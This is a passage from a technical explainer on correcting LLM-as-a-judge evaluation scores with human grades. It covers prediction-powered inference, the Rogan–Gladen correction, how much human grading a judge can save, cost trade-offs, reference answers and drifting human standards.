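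Another method matches weighted PPI without needing λ. It uses the human sample to estimate how often people pass answers with each automated verdict, then applies those rates to the large set. In the worked example, people passed 82.9% of the answers the judge passed and 12.5% of those it failed. The judge passed 78% of the large set and failed 22%, and 82.9% of 78% plus 12.5% of 22% is 67.4%, the same estimate as weighted PPI. This method is more useful for scores on a scale. If a judge's scores of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to average human grades of 1, 2 and 9, no single weight can describe the relationship, but the developer can still look up the average human grade for each score. In simulations of this kind, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals from the look-up method than from weighted PPI.

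They also simulated pass-or-fail judges with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. Weighted PPI typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were only 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from weighted PPI.

A test on real votes was less encouraging. Chen and colleagues took between 414 and 494 Arena votes for each of three contests between Claude Opus 4 and another model. They treated a tenth of the votes as the human sample, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The average widths of the 90% intervals were:

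| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| Weighted PPI and its equivalents | 27 to 30 points |
| Plain PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

An interval at least 76 points wide gives almost no information about a win rate. Even the best methods may not have gained anything from the judges, since a standard interval computed from 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges predicted these votes poorly, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. Anyone who wanted to use the judges still needed the correction, because in three of the six combinations of judge and contest, the interval around the uncorrected score never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

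### When the human sample comes from somewhere else

Rogan–Gladen's one advantage appears when the human grades come from a different set of answers. For example, a developer may want to save money by reusing last year's sample to correct the scores of this year's system.

PPI assumes that the average gap between human and automated grades is the same in both sets. This fails if the new system is better or worse than the old one, even if the judge hasn't changed. The judge in Lee and colleagues' earlier example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Suppose people graded an old system with 75% good answers, where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. The new system has only 50% good answers, but the judge passes 60% of them all. Plain PPI measures no bias on the old system, so it subtracts nothing and gives 60%. Weighted PPI gives 66%, which is even further off, because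 it relies partly on the human average for the old system. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the share of good answers in the human sample ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed. A developer who uses Rogan–Gladen can therefore include a higher share of bad answers in the human sample than the system normally gives. This is useful when bad answers are rare, because a random sample might contain too few of them to measure specificity.

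However, Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. The experiments on judge errors give many reasons to doubt this. For example, a judge that rewards confident answers will pass more of the bad answers from a confident system. Suppose the 10,000 answers in the worked example came from a new system that was exactly as good as the old one, but the judge's pass rate was 3 percentage points higher because of the answers' style. This would add 5.2 points to the Rogan–Gladen estimate, 3 points to plain PPI and 2.1 points to weighted PPI.

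If a judge passes more answers from a new system than from the old one, the new system may be better or the judge may be treating it more leniently. The Rogan–Gladen correction scales up the whole change as if it were all due to quality. Old human grades can't show which explanation is right, so the only remedy is to have people grade some of the new system's answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how badly the assumption can fail. The experiment compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using the known correct answers in place of human grades. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. A "shared sample" comes from only one of the two models.

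| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared sample | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, a sample for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Weighted PPI, a sample for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction made the error in the comparison much larger, and its interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so error rates measured on one model could not be used to correct the other's scores. Using separate samples removed the false certainty from Rogan–Gladen, but the interval was then too wide to be useful. Only weighted PPI correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true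 value. PPI is unbiased on average over many possible samples, but the estimate from a single sample can still be far off.

The same results show why a human sample from one task shouldn't be used to correct scores on another. On Gemma's answers, Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 in maths and 0.09 in biology. Chen and colleagues' Arena data suggest that even a change of opponent can change a judge's error rates. GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 74% when Claude Opus 4 faced Gemini 2.5 Flash and 44% when it faced Qwen3-235B, but each figure is based on only about 25 votes, so part of the difference may be chance.

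A developer can check whether sharing is safe by measuring J separately for each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting both values and their difference, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if J is low or the difference is clearly not zero. In biology, this check would have clearly shown a problem with sharing. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a winner between two practically tied models. The check also requires human grades for every system, which removes much of the saving from sharing. The check makes more sense for a developer who will use the same judge and systems many times.

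Weighted PPI with a random human-graded sample from each system is the better choice for most evaluations. Rogan–Gladen is worth considering when the share of good answers has changed, the judge is accurate, and direct evidence shows that its error rates have stayed the same.

### Very small human samples

Weighted PPI is guaranteed not to lose precision only if the developer knows the best λ. In practice, the developer must estimate λ from the human sample, and an estimate based on a few grades can be far off. Suppose a person grades ten answers and passes eight, while the judge passes nine. If the person also failed the one answer that the judge failed, the estimated λ is 0.89. If the person passed it, the estimate is −0.22, and a higher automated pass rate would then lower the system's estimated score.

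Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, studied this problem with more than 50,000 prompts and responses that people had labelled by whether the language model refused to answer. They repeatedly drew a small human sample and 1,000 automated labels, estimated the refusal rate, and compared the estimate with the true rate. With all the models pooled, weighted PPI gave more accurate estimates than human labels alone. For individual models, its effect ranged from cutting the average error by about 30% to raising it by up to 20%.

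The main difference between these two models was that the automated labels varied half as much for the one on which PPI failed. The formula for λ divides by the variance of these labels, so when it is small, a slight error in the covariance becomes a large error in λ. A judge that passes nearly everything or nearly nothing is therefore the riskiest kind to combine with a small human sample. Estimating λ from the same grades it then adjusts can also introduce a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

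Eyre and Madras's simplest repair adds a positive number, α, to the denominator:

λ = Cov(human grade, automated grade) / [Var(automated grade) + α]

This technique, known as ridge regression, pulls λ towards zero and the estimate towards the human average. An α equal to the variance halves λ, so the two estimates in the ten-answer example become 0.44 and −0.11. The developer chooses α by cross-validation, fitting λ on part of the human sample and testing it on the rest. A second repair fits an S-shaped curve instead of a single weight. On the data where ordinary weighted PPI was up to 20% worse than human labels alone, both repairs were about 10% better than human labels alone.

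The repairs helped most with around 20 human labels. With larger samples, the ridge version gave nearly the same results as ordinary weighted PPI. The ridge version is the safer default because the S-shaped version, unless the developer scales it down, can give very poor estimates when the human sample is almost as large as the automated one.

### Setting limits on the judge's error rates

Another way to make estimates from a small human sample more stable is to rule out implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity together by finding the combination that makes all the observed grades most likely. Without limits on the error rates, this method is as precise as weighted PPI in large samples. They then limit each error rate to a range, calculated from the human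 sample, that should contain it with 75% probability.

In the worked example, the limits would be roughly 93% to 97% for sensitivity and 55% to 68% for specificity. They would not change the estimate, because the best-fitting error rates already fall within them. If the judge had passed 85% of the 10,000 answers instead of 78%, the best fit without limits would explain the high pass rate partly by an unusually lenient judge, with a specificity of only about 47%. The limits exclude a specificity that low, so good answers would have to account for more of the high pass rate.

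On two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot responses, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with weighted PPI and similar methods. Mean squared error combines bias and variance, and a 9% reduction is about what 10% more human grades would achieve. Shen and colleagues reduced it further, by up to about 30% when human grades were scarce, by grouping the answers according to the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group. This larger gain is plausible because a judge probably makes more mistakes when it is unsure, which a single pair of error rates doesn't account for.

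The method accepts a small bias in exchange for lower variance. If the limits are wrong, having the judge grade more answers does not remove the bias, so the tradeoff is worthwhile only while the human sample is small. Shen and colleagues show theoretically that when bad answers are rare, the most important error rate to know is how often the judge fails good ones. If only 2% of answers are bad, even a slight error in that rate affects the other 98% and produces many false alarms. The theory covers only limits that fix each error rate at a single value. Only the experiments support the version they recommend, which uses ranges estimated from the same human grades.

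### Adapting to the judge's quality

Some developers only need to be confident that a system's failure rate is below a limit. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) designed a test for this, R-AutoEval+, in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*. The test limits the risk of wrongly approving a system at any sample size, whereas most of the methods above rely on formulas that are exact only for large samples.

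The test keeps a running tally of the evidence. Suppose a version uses only human grades and the limit is a failure rate of 12%. The tally starts at 1, and the developer multiplies it by 1.06 for each answer that passes and by 0.56 for each one that fails. If the true failure rate is exactly 12%, the tally stays the same on average, because 0.88 × 1.06 + 0.12 × 0.56 = 1. If the failure rate is higher, the tally shrinks on average. In either case, the tally has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so the developer can approve the system when it does. A system with a true failure rate of 5% would typically reach 10 after about 90 answers.

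Automated grades can speed up the test. Each step can use a small PPI estimate, which combines one human grade with several automated ones, instead of a human grade alone. But a poor automated judge adds noise and slows the test down. R-AutoEval+ therefore runs several tallies side by side, each giving the judge's grades a different weight between 0 and 1. As grades come in, it gives more influence to the tallies that have grown fastest.

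Park and colleagues simulated a system with a failure rate of 10% and a limit of 12%. When the judge was right 99% of the time, the test settled on a weight of about 0.9. At 90% accuracy it settled on about 0.5, and at 70% it gave the judge no weight. The developer doesn't need to know in advance how accurate the judge is, or to estimate a single λ from the first few grades.

They then used the test to find the smallest compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, that lost no more than 10% in performance on trivia questions. Choosing by the judge's uncorrected scores or by a plain average of the known answers led to versions that broke this limit, because neither method allowed for chance. The versions chosen with R-AutoEval+ stayed within the limit. With a good judge, they were smaller than those chosen with a comparable test that used only the known answers. With a poor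 judge, R-AutoEval+ did about as well as that test.

R-AutoEval+ comes with a guarantee against wrong approvals and a guarantee that it needs no more human grades than a human-only test. The second is weaker because it holds only when the developer demands a very low risk of error. Both require the human-graded answers to be a random sample from the system under test, so neither applies if the developer reuses grades from an older system.

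## How much human grading a judge can save

In the worked example of weighted PPI, 200 human grades plus a judge gave an estimate as precise as about 330 human grades alone. The ratio, about 1.65, is the **sample efficiency factor**, which is how many times larger the human sample would have to be to reach the same precision without the judge. A factor of 2 means that the developer can halve the human sample.

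Dorner and colleagues proved that this factor has an upper limit:

sample efficiency factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is Pearson's correlation between the automated and human grades of one system's answers. Weighted PPI gets closer to the limit as the judge grades more answers, but it can't go past it. The share of human grades that the judge saves is therefore at most ρ², so a moderate correlation saves little:

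| Correlation (ρ) | Highest possible factor | Human grades saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |

GPT-4o's average correlation with people on JUDGE-BENCH was 0.50, which would save roughly a quarter of the human grades. The actual saving may be smaller, because when researchers pool the answers of several systems, part of the correlation comes from the judge's ability to tell good systems from bad ones. That ability doesn't help it find the bad answers of a single system.

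### Why the factor is often below two

A developer usually wants to evaluate a new model, which may be better than the model judging it. For this case, Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the new model's score, ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most 2.

A judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the system it grades raises too many false alarms. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers, so it also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, its 100 mistakes must all be correct answers that it marked wrong. If it catches only 60, it has missed 40, and its other 60 mistakes are correct answers that it marked wrong. Either way, only half of the answers it marks wrong are wrong. If it made more than 100 mistakes,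 that share would be below half.

For pass-or-fail grades, ρ² is the product of two differences:

ρ² = (share of bad answers among those the judge fails − share among those it passes) × (share of bad answers the judge fails − share of good answers it fails)

The first difference can't exceed one half, because at most half of the failed answers are bad. The second is Youden's J, which can't exceed 1, so ρ² is at most one half. In the example, the judge that catches all 100 bad answers has a ρ² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8, while the one that catches 60 has a ρ² of 0.24 and a factor of 1.3. The theorem requires an agreement rate of at least 50% to exclude judges that are reliably wrong, since a developer could reverse their verdicts.

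A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with people as often as the system was right. The theorem therefore applies to any judge that agrees with people no more often than this. A judge with 90% agreement is far above that level when the system is right 60% of the time, but below it when the system is right 95% of the time. A judge can become less useful as systems improve, even if its agreement rate stays the same.

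The limit is much lower when a judge grades a better model by comparing the model's answers with the judge's own. If each question has two options and the model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge is worth at most an extra 12.5% of human grades, a factor of 1.125.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for real models from 2024. On MMLU, they again marked models' answers against the judge's own answers, using leading models as judges. The limit was above 2 only when these judges graded Llama-2 7B, a much weaker model, and it was often far below 2. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, the limit was below 2 for all six chatbots, though close to 2 for some. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was below 2 even when the strongest model they tried judged the weakest. These figures assume an unlimited supply of automated grades, so the savings in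 practice would be somewhat smaller.

### Ways round the limit

A judge can save more human grading if it makes fewer mistakes than the system it grades. This is most likely when checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a judge with a reference solution can grade a proof that it couldn't have written. Developers can also train a specialised judge if they have plenty of human grades for the task. Or they can use a strong judge to grade a weaker system that they want to deploy because it is cheap.

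Dorner and colleagues extended the theorem to such judges. If a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the limit is 2/ε, which is 4 for a judge that makes half as many. For a judge that only passes or fails answers, counting false alarms gives a slightly lower limit of 1 + 1/ε, or 3 in this case. If the system gives 100 bad answers and the judge makes 50 mistakes, at best it catches all 100 and wrongly fails 50 good ones. Two thirds of the answers it fails are bad, and ρ² is at most two thirds.

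A judge can also give a confidence score instead of a plain pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU with Llama-3.1 405B as the judge, using the probability it assigned to each system's answer as the automated grade. This raised the factor for every system they tested. But the factor stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. It was just above 2 for Llama-3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

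The developer could also use stratified sampling, dividing the questions into groups, making a separate estimate for each and combining the estimates. A judge that is weaker than the system overall may still be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues found little to gain from this across the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, it exceeded 2 in six subjects for one judge and in one subject for the other.

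The theorem also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts. If the majority of crowdworkers agrees with experts less often than the system is right, crowdworkers' grades can at most halve the number of expert grades needed.

### Savings in practice

In practice, judges have mostly saved far less than half of the human grading. Dorner and colleagues cite Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, who used human grades to correct the automatic metrics available in 2018 and improved efficiency by only about 10%. In later studies that used PPI with language models, adding the judge seldom helped more than collecting 50% more human grades would have, and never as much as doubling them.

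Machine translation is a good field for measuring savings, because people have already scored many systems' translations of the same texts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used six datasets from WMT, an annual translation conference. Each dataset contains human scores for 11 to 17 systems on more than 1,000 texts, along with scores from 25 to 35 automatic metrics. For every pair of systems, they treated the average difference in human scores across the full dataset as the true difference. They then repeatedly drew samples with human scores for 20 to 200 texts and only automatic scores for another 800, and tried to estimate the true difference from each sample.

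One of the metrics, GEMBA, prompts a language model to score translations. On its own, it produced very narrow 95% confidence intervals, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA with human scores contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

To compare metrics, Gao and colleagues defined a **saving ratio**, the average share of human scores that a metric saves when an evaluator compares two systems. For each pair of systems, they subtract one system's human score from the other's on every text, then do the same with the metric's scores. The saving for the pair is the squared correlation between the two sets of differences, and the saving ratio is the average over all pairs. The table gives the ratio for the best metric in each dataset, the middle-ranked metric,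 and BLEU, an old measure of word overlap.

| Dataset | Best metric | Middle metric | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 7.2% | 4.3% |

Even the highest saving, 18.6%, corresponds to a sample efficiency factor of only 1.23. Many of the best metrics were specialised models trained on human ratings of translations. Versions of GEMBA, tested on three of the datasets, saved 6% to 9%. Today's language models might save more, but they would have to be much better than these metrics to save half of the human scores.

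These savings are small partly because it is hard to use a metric to compare two systems on the same text. A metric can correctly give both translations of a difficult text low scores, as people do, without showing which translation is better. A metric can also rank systems well but save little human grading. On Japanese–English, the XLsim metric's average scores correlated at 0.99 with the human averages, but its saving ratio was 5.6%.

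The saving ratio is a theoretical figure, so Gao and colleagues compared it with actual savings. They counted how many human scores a statistical test needed to detect each difference between systems 80% of the time, with and without each metric. Metrics with higher saving ratios saved more human scores, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 across the six datasets.

An evaluator can often save more human grading by having people grade both systems on the same inputs than by adding an automated metric. When Gao and colleagues used different texts for each system, the variance of the human estimate rose by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset, and an evaluator would need to collect the same percentage more human scores to make up for it. In five of the six datasets, using the same texts saved more than adding the best metric.

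A judge that passes too many bad answers may save very little human grading. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that looks up documents before answering questions. They started with 200 answers whose correct grades they knew, then added as many as 5,000 more that only GPT-4o-mini had graded. GPT-4o-mini passed 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the incorrect ones, so it passed about 57% of all answers although only about 30% were correct.

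| Extra automated grades | Width of 95% interval | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 11.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 5,000 | 11.5 points | 2.3 points |

The 5,000 automated grades narrowed the interval about as much as 35 more correct grades would have. This is close to the theoretical limit, since the judge's error rates imply a ρ² of about 0.17, which limits the gain to a factor of about 1.2. A judge that marked every answer as failing would have agreed with the correct grades slightly more often than this one did.

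However, the judge may have been better than these figures suggest. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes were probably cases where it accepted a correct answer worded differently. Human graders might have agreed with the judge more often.

### Planning the human sample

Evaluators often use human grades only to check that a judge agrees with people well enough, and then report the automated score alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping the human grades in the estimate and deciding in advance how many to collect. In this two-stage design, the judge first grades all N answers, and people then grade a random sample of n of them.

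The estimate works like PPI, except that the evaluator divides each gap between a human grade and the judge's prediction by the answer's chance of being chosen for human grading. If people grade one answer in ten, each gap counts ten times, because it stands for ten answers.

To plan a study, the evaluator first works out how many human grades it would need without a judge, using an ordinary sample-size calculation. Call this number n₀. Kim's variance formula then gives the number of human grades needed with a judge:

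n = n₀ × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n₀/N)

Suppose n₀ is 200, and earlier data suggest that ρ² is 0.7. The evaluator needs 65 human grades if the judge grades 2,000 answers, and 93 if it grades only 400. Even with unlimited automated grades, the number can't fall below 200 × 0.3 = 60. With a weak judge, extra automated grades save very few human grades. When n₀ is 100 and ρ² is 0.1, raising the number of automated grades from 200 to 400 reduces the human sample only from 95 to 92.

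The evaluator has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and an estimate from a small pilot can be badly wrong. If 30 pilot grades give a ρ² of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.47 to 0.85. With 2,000 automated grades, matching the precision of 200 human grades would then require from about 34 to 112 human grades. An evaluator who planned for a ρ² of 0.7 and collected 65 human grades would get the precision of about 120 if ρ² was really 0.47. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or calculating the sample size for a range of values.

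Very small human samples also make statistical tests less reliable. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons of two equally good systems using 20 human grades. A standard test based on the combined estimate should have found a false difference 5% of the time, but it did so up to 12.3% of the time, mainly because it relied on several variances and correlations estimated from so few grades.

A permutation test largely avoided this error. It randomly flips the sign of the difference between the systems on some inputs, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times. If few of these estimates are as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes the differences are symmetric around their average, and it detects real differences slightly less often than the standard test.

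### Where to spend the human grades

A judge may predict human grades well for some kinds of output and poorly for others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across the 21 qualities they graded. People should then grade more of the output on which the judge is least predictable.

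In Kim's example, the judge grades 500 answers of each of two kinds, with a ρ² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The evaluator wants an estimate as precise as 200 human grades would give. The design with the fewest human grades uses 33 for the first kind and 61 for the second, or 94 in total. Another design with the same precision uses 150 and 45, or 195 in total.

The best probability of selecting an item for human grading is proportional to √(1 − ρ²) for its kind. Here the values are 0.45 and 0.84, so people should grade nearly twice as large a share of the second kind. The final estimate must correct for these unequal probabilities, or the second kind will count too much.

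A simple random sample, which selects both kinds at the same rate, would require about 101 human grades, only seven more than the best design. Kim found savings of up to 12.9% when the two values of ρ² were 0.8 and 0.1, but barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3. If an evaluator has only a rough idea of where the judge is weak, a simple random sample is probably the better choice, because a wrong guess can add more human grades than a right one would save.

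### How prices decide the split

The number of human grades also depends on what each kind of grade costs. In Kim's design, the variance is proportional to

(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N

More human grades reduce the first part, which comes from what the judge can't predict, and more automated grades reduce the second. Minimising the total cost for a given precision leads to this ratio:

N/n = √[ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × price of a human grade / price of an automated grade]

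Because of the square root, making automated grades 100 times cheaper raises the best ratio only tenfold. The table shows the cheapest way to get the precision of 200 human grades when an automated grade costs two cents. It compares a specialist who charges $42 per grade with a crowdworker who charges $1. A ρ² of 0.5 is the most the factor-of-two theorem allows, and 0.15 is close to the result for the best metrics in the translation study.

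| Price of a human grade | ρ² | Human grades | Automated grades | Total cost | Cost without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $42 | 0.5 | 102 | 4,700 | $4,390 | $8,400 |
| $42 | 0.15 | 172 | 3,300 | $7,270 | $8,400 |
| $1 | 0.5 | 114 | 810 | $130 | $200 |
| $1 | 0.15 | 180 | 530 | $191 | $200 |

Even the weaker judge saves over $1,100 when the human graders are specialists, but it saves only $9 with crowdworkers, which wouldn't pay for the time needed to write and test its prompt. When ρ² is 0.15, the judge saves money only if a human grade costs at least 25 times as much as an automated one, but when ρ² is 0.5, six times as much is enough. As human grades become more expensive, the share of the cost that the judge saves approaches ρ². On a benchmark like GDPval, where an expert needs over an hour for one comparison, the price of the automated grades hardly matters.

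The price of an automated grade should include the cost of producing the extra output to be graded, which can be high for agents that work for hours. The PaperBench judge costs about $66 per submission. If an expert needed 20 hours at $100 an hour to grade one, the human grade would cost about 30 times as much. A judge with a ρ² of 0.15 would then save less than 2% of the cost, and running the agent to produce more submissions would probably cost more than that saving.

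### Choosing outputs for checking a judge

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know how well a judge agrees with people, for example to decide whether to use it at all. A small random sample can give a misleading answer because it may happen to contain unusually easy or difficult items. Unell and colleagues developed Metric Match to choose a more typical sample. It works as follows:

1. The judge and several other language models grade every item.
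2. The evaluator calculates how strongly the judge's grades correlate with the other models' grades across all items.
3. The evaluator draws 20 random samples of the size that people can afford to grade, and calculates the same correlation in each.
4. People grade the sample whose correlation is closest to that of the full set.

For instance, if the judge's correlation with the other models is 0.70 across all items, the evaluator would choose a sample in which it is 0.69 over one in which it is 0.55. The method assumes that a sample typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. If the two are unrelated, the chosen sample should be about as good as any other random sample.

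Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match on 15 datasets with four measures of agreement. Its average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer human grades to reach the same accuracy. In a medical example, it saved 25 five-minute labels, which would cost $1,041.67 at $500 an hour. The advantage was smaller when the evaluator only needed to know whether a judge's agreement was above a required level. In that case, Metric Match did better than random selection in 65% of comparisons.

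Unlike random selection, Metric Match doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. Unell and colleagues accept this because an unbiased estimate from a few grades can still be far from the true value. But PPI and Kim's design require a random sample, so an evaluator who also wants to correct a system's score needs to draw one separately.

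## Building human judgement into the judge

Statistical correction adjusts a judge's score after grading. People can also improve the judge beforehand by giving it correct answers to check against, criteria to apply, graded examples to follow, or thousands of human grades to learn from.

### Reference answers

On MT-Bench's maths questions, GPT-4 made fewer grading mistakes when it first wrote its own solution and used it as a reference. This helps only if the solution is right. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 lost a minus sign and got 0, so a judge that relied on this reference would mark every correct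 answer wrong.

The researchers corrected these references and worked with finance experts to write 160 new questions with answers, which took about an hour per question. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Analysts with finance degrees, three per answer, marked the 1,200 answers right or wrong, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13% without a clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the same answers with no reference, with a reference they had written, and with the human reference. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts, split by whether the judge could answer the question itself.

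| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human | Could not answer: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

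On questions the judges could not answer, their verdicts were close to chance without human help. Having the judges write their own reference answers made little difference, because those answers were usually wrong. A human reference raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81. The reference mattered more than the choice of judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts better with a human reference than GPT-4o did with its own. An average over all questions can hide this weakness, because a judge that can answer most of them will still look good overall.

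The analysts also had the human references when they marked the answers. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the judge and the analysts using the same references, and a mistake in those references would have misled both. The models are old, and a current one could answer many more of these questions. But developers usually test new systems on questions that are hard for today's models, including the judge.

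Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges deliberately wrong references, which led them to reject many correct answers. Reference answers to unrelated questions did not have this effect, so an almost correct reference can be worse than an irrelevant one. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as human-written references once people had confirmed that they were correct, and checking an answer is usually quicker than writing one. However, judges were especially lenient towards their own answers when they also used their own references.

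A reference takes the same amount of expert work however many systems it is used to grade. If ten systems answer the 160 finance questions, the experts' 160 hours of work cover 1,600 answers, and an eleventh system would require no more of their time.

### Criteria that change during grading

An essay or a product description has no single right answer, so people have to supply the criteria for judging it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers do this. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer edits. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as short programs and others as prompts for an automated judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks a few outputs as good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks.

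The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while SPADE's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. One of SPADE's checks only searched for phrases such as "never order". EvalGen used only 16 human grades, while SPADE used all 100, so a little human input on the criteria helped more than many extra grades. But on a second task, extracting information from medical calls, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs.

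Nine developers then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, on a system that picks out well-known people and organisations from tweets. As they graded, they kept adding new criteria and reinterpreting old ones, and sometimes went back to change earlier grades. Even the two developers who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterwards. Shankar and colleagues call this **criteria drift**: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading.

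Suppose a developer starts with the rule that the system should name only well-known people. The fifth output names a local politician who has a short Wikipedia page. The developer decides that this is fine, and now has to reconsider the second output, which they had failed for naming a minor footballer. They could not easily have settled this in advance, because the question had not occurred to them.

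Therefore, no one can finish a rubric before reading some of the outputs it will apply to. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. Grades given before the criteria settled also need to be checked again. The study can't show how much criteria drift changes a system's score, because it involved nine volunteers, one short session each and no comparison group. EvalGen didn't solve the problem. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, the developers answered 3.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

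### Standards that change over months

Later research found that people's standards also change over much longer periods. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, along with control ideas used to measure how their standards had changed. If a scientist rated the control ideas half a point lower the second time, one of the corrections added half a point to that scientist's second ratings of the AI ideas. The paper warns that when developers tune a system to people's criteria at one moment, the improvement may disappear once those criteria change.

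In the largest study of this kind, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can call both answers bad instead of choosing one. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

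Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than those who had arrived in 2023. Better models had presumably raised everyone's expectations. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, but visitors called both answers bad about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%).

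The researchers could not read the prompts, so they can't fully rule out that visitors asked harder questions, but the rise remained after they controlled for the prompts' language and several labels of difficulty. They also identified voters by network address, which several people may share.

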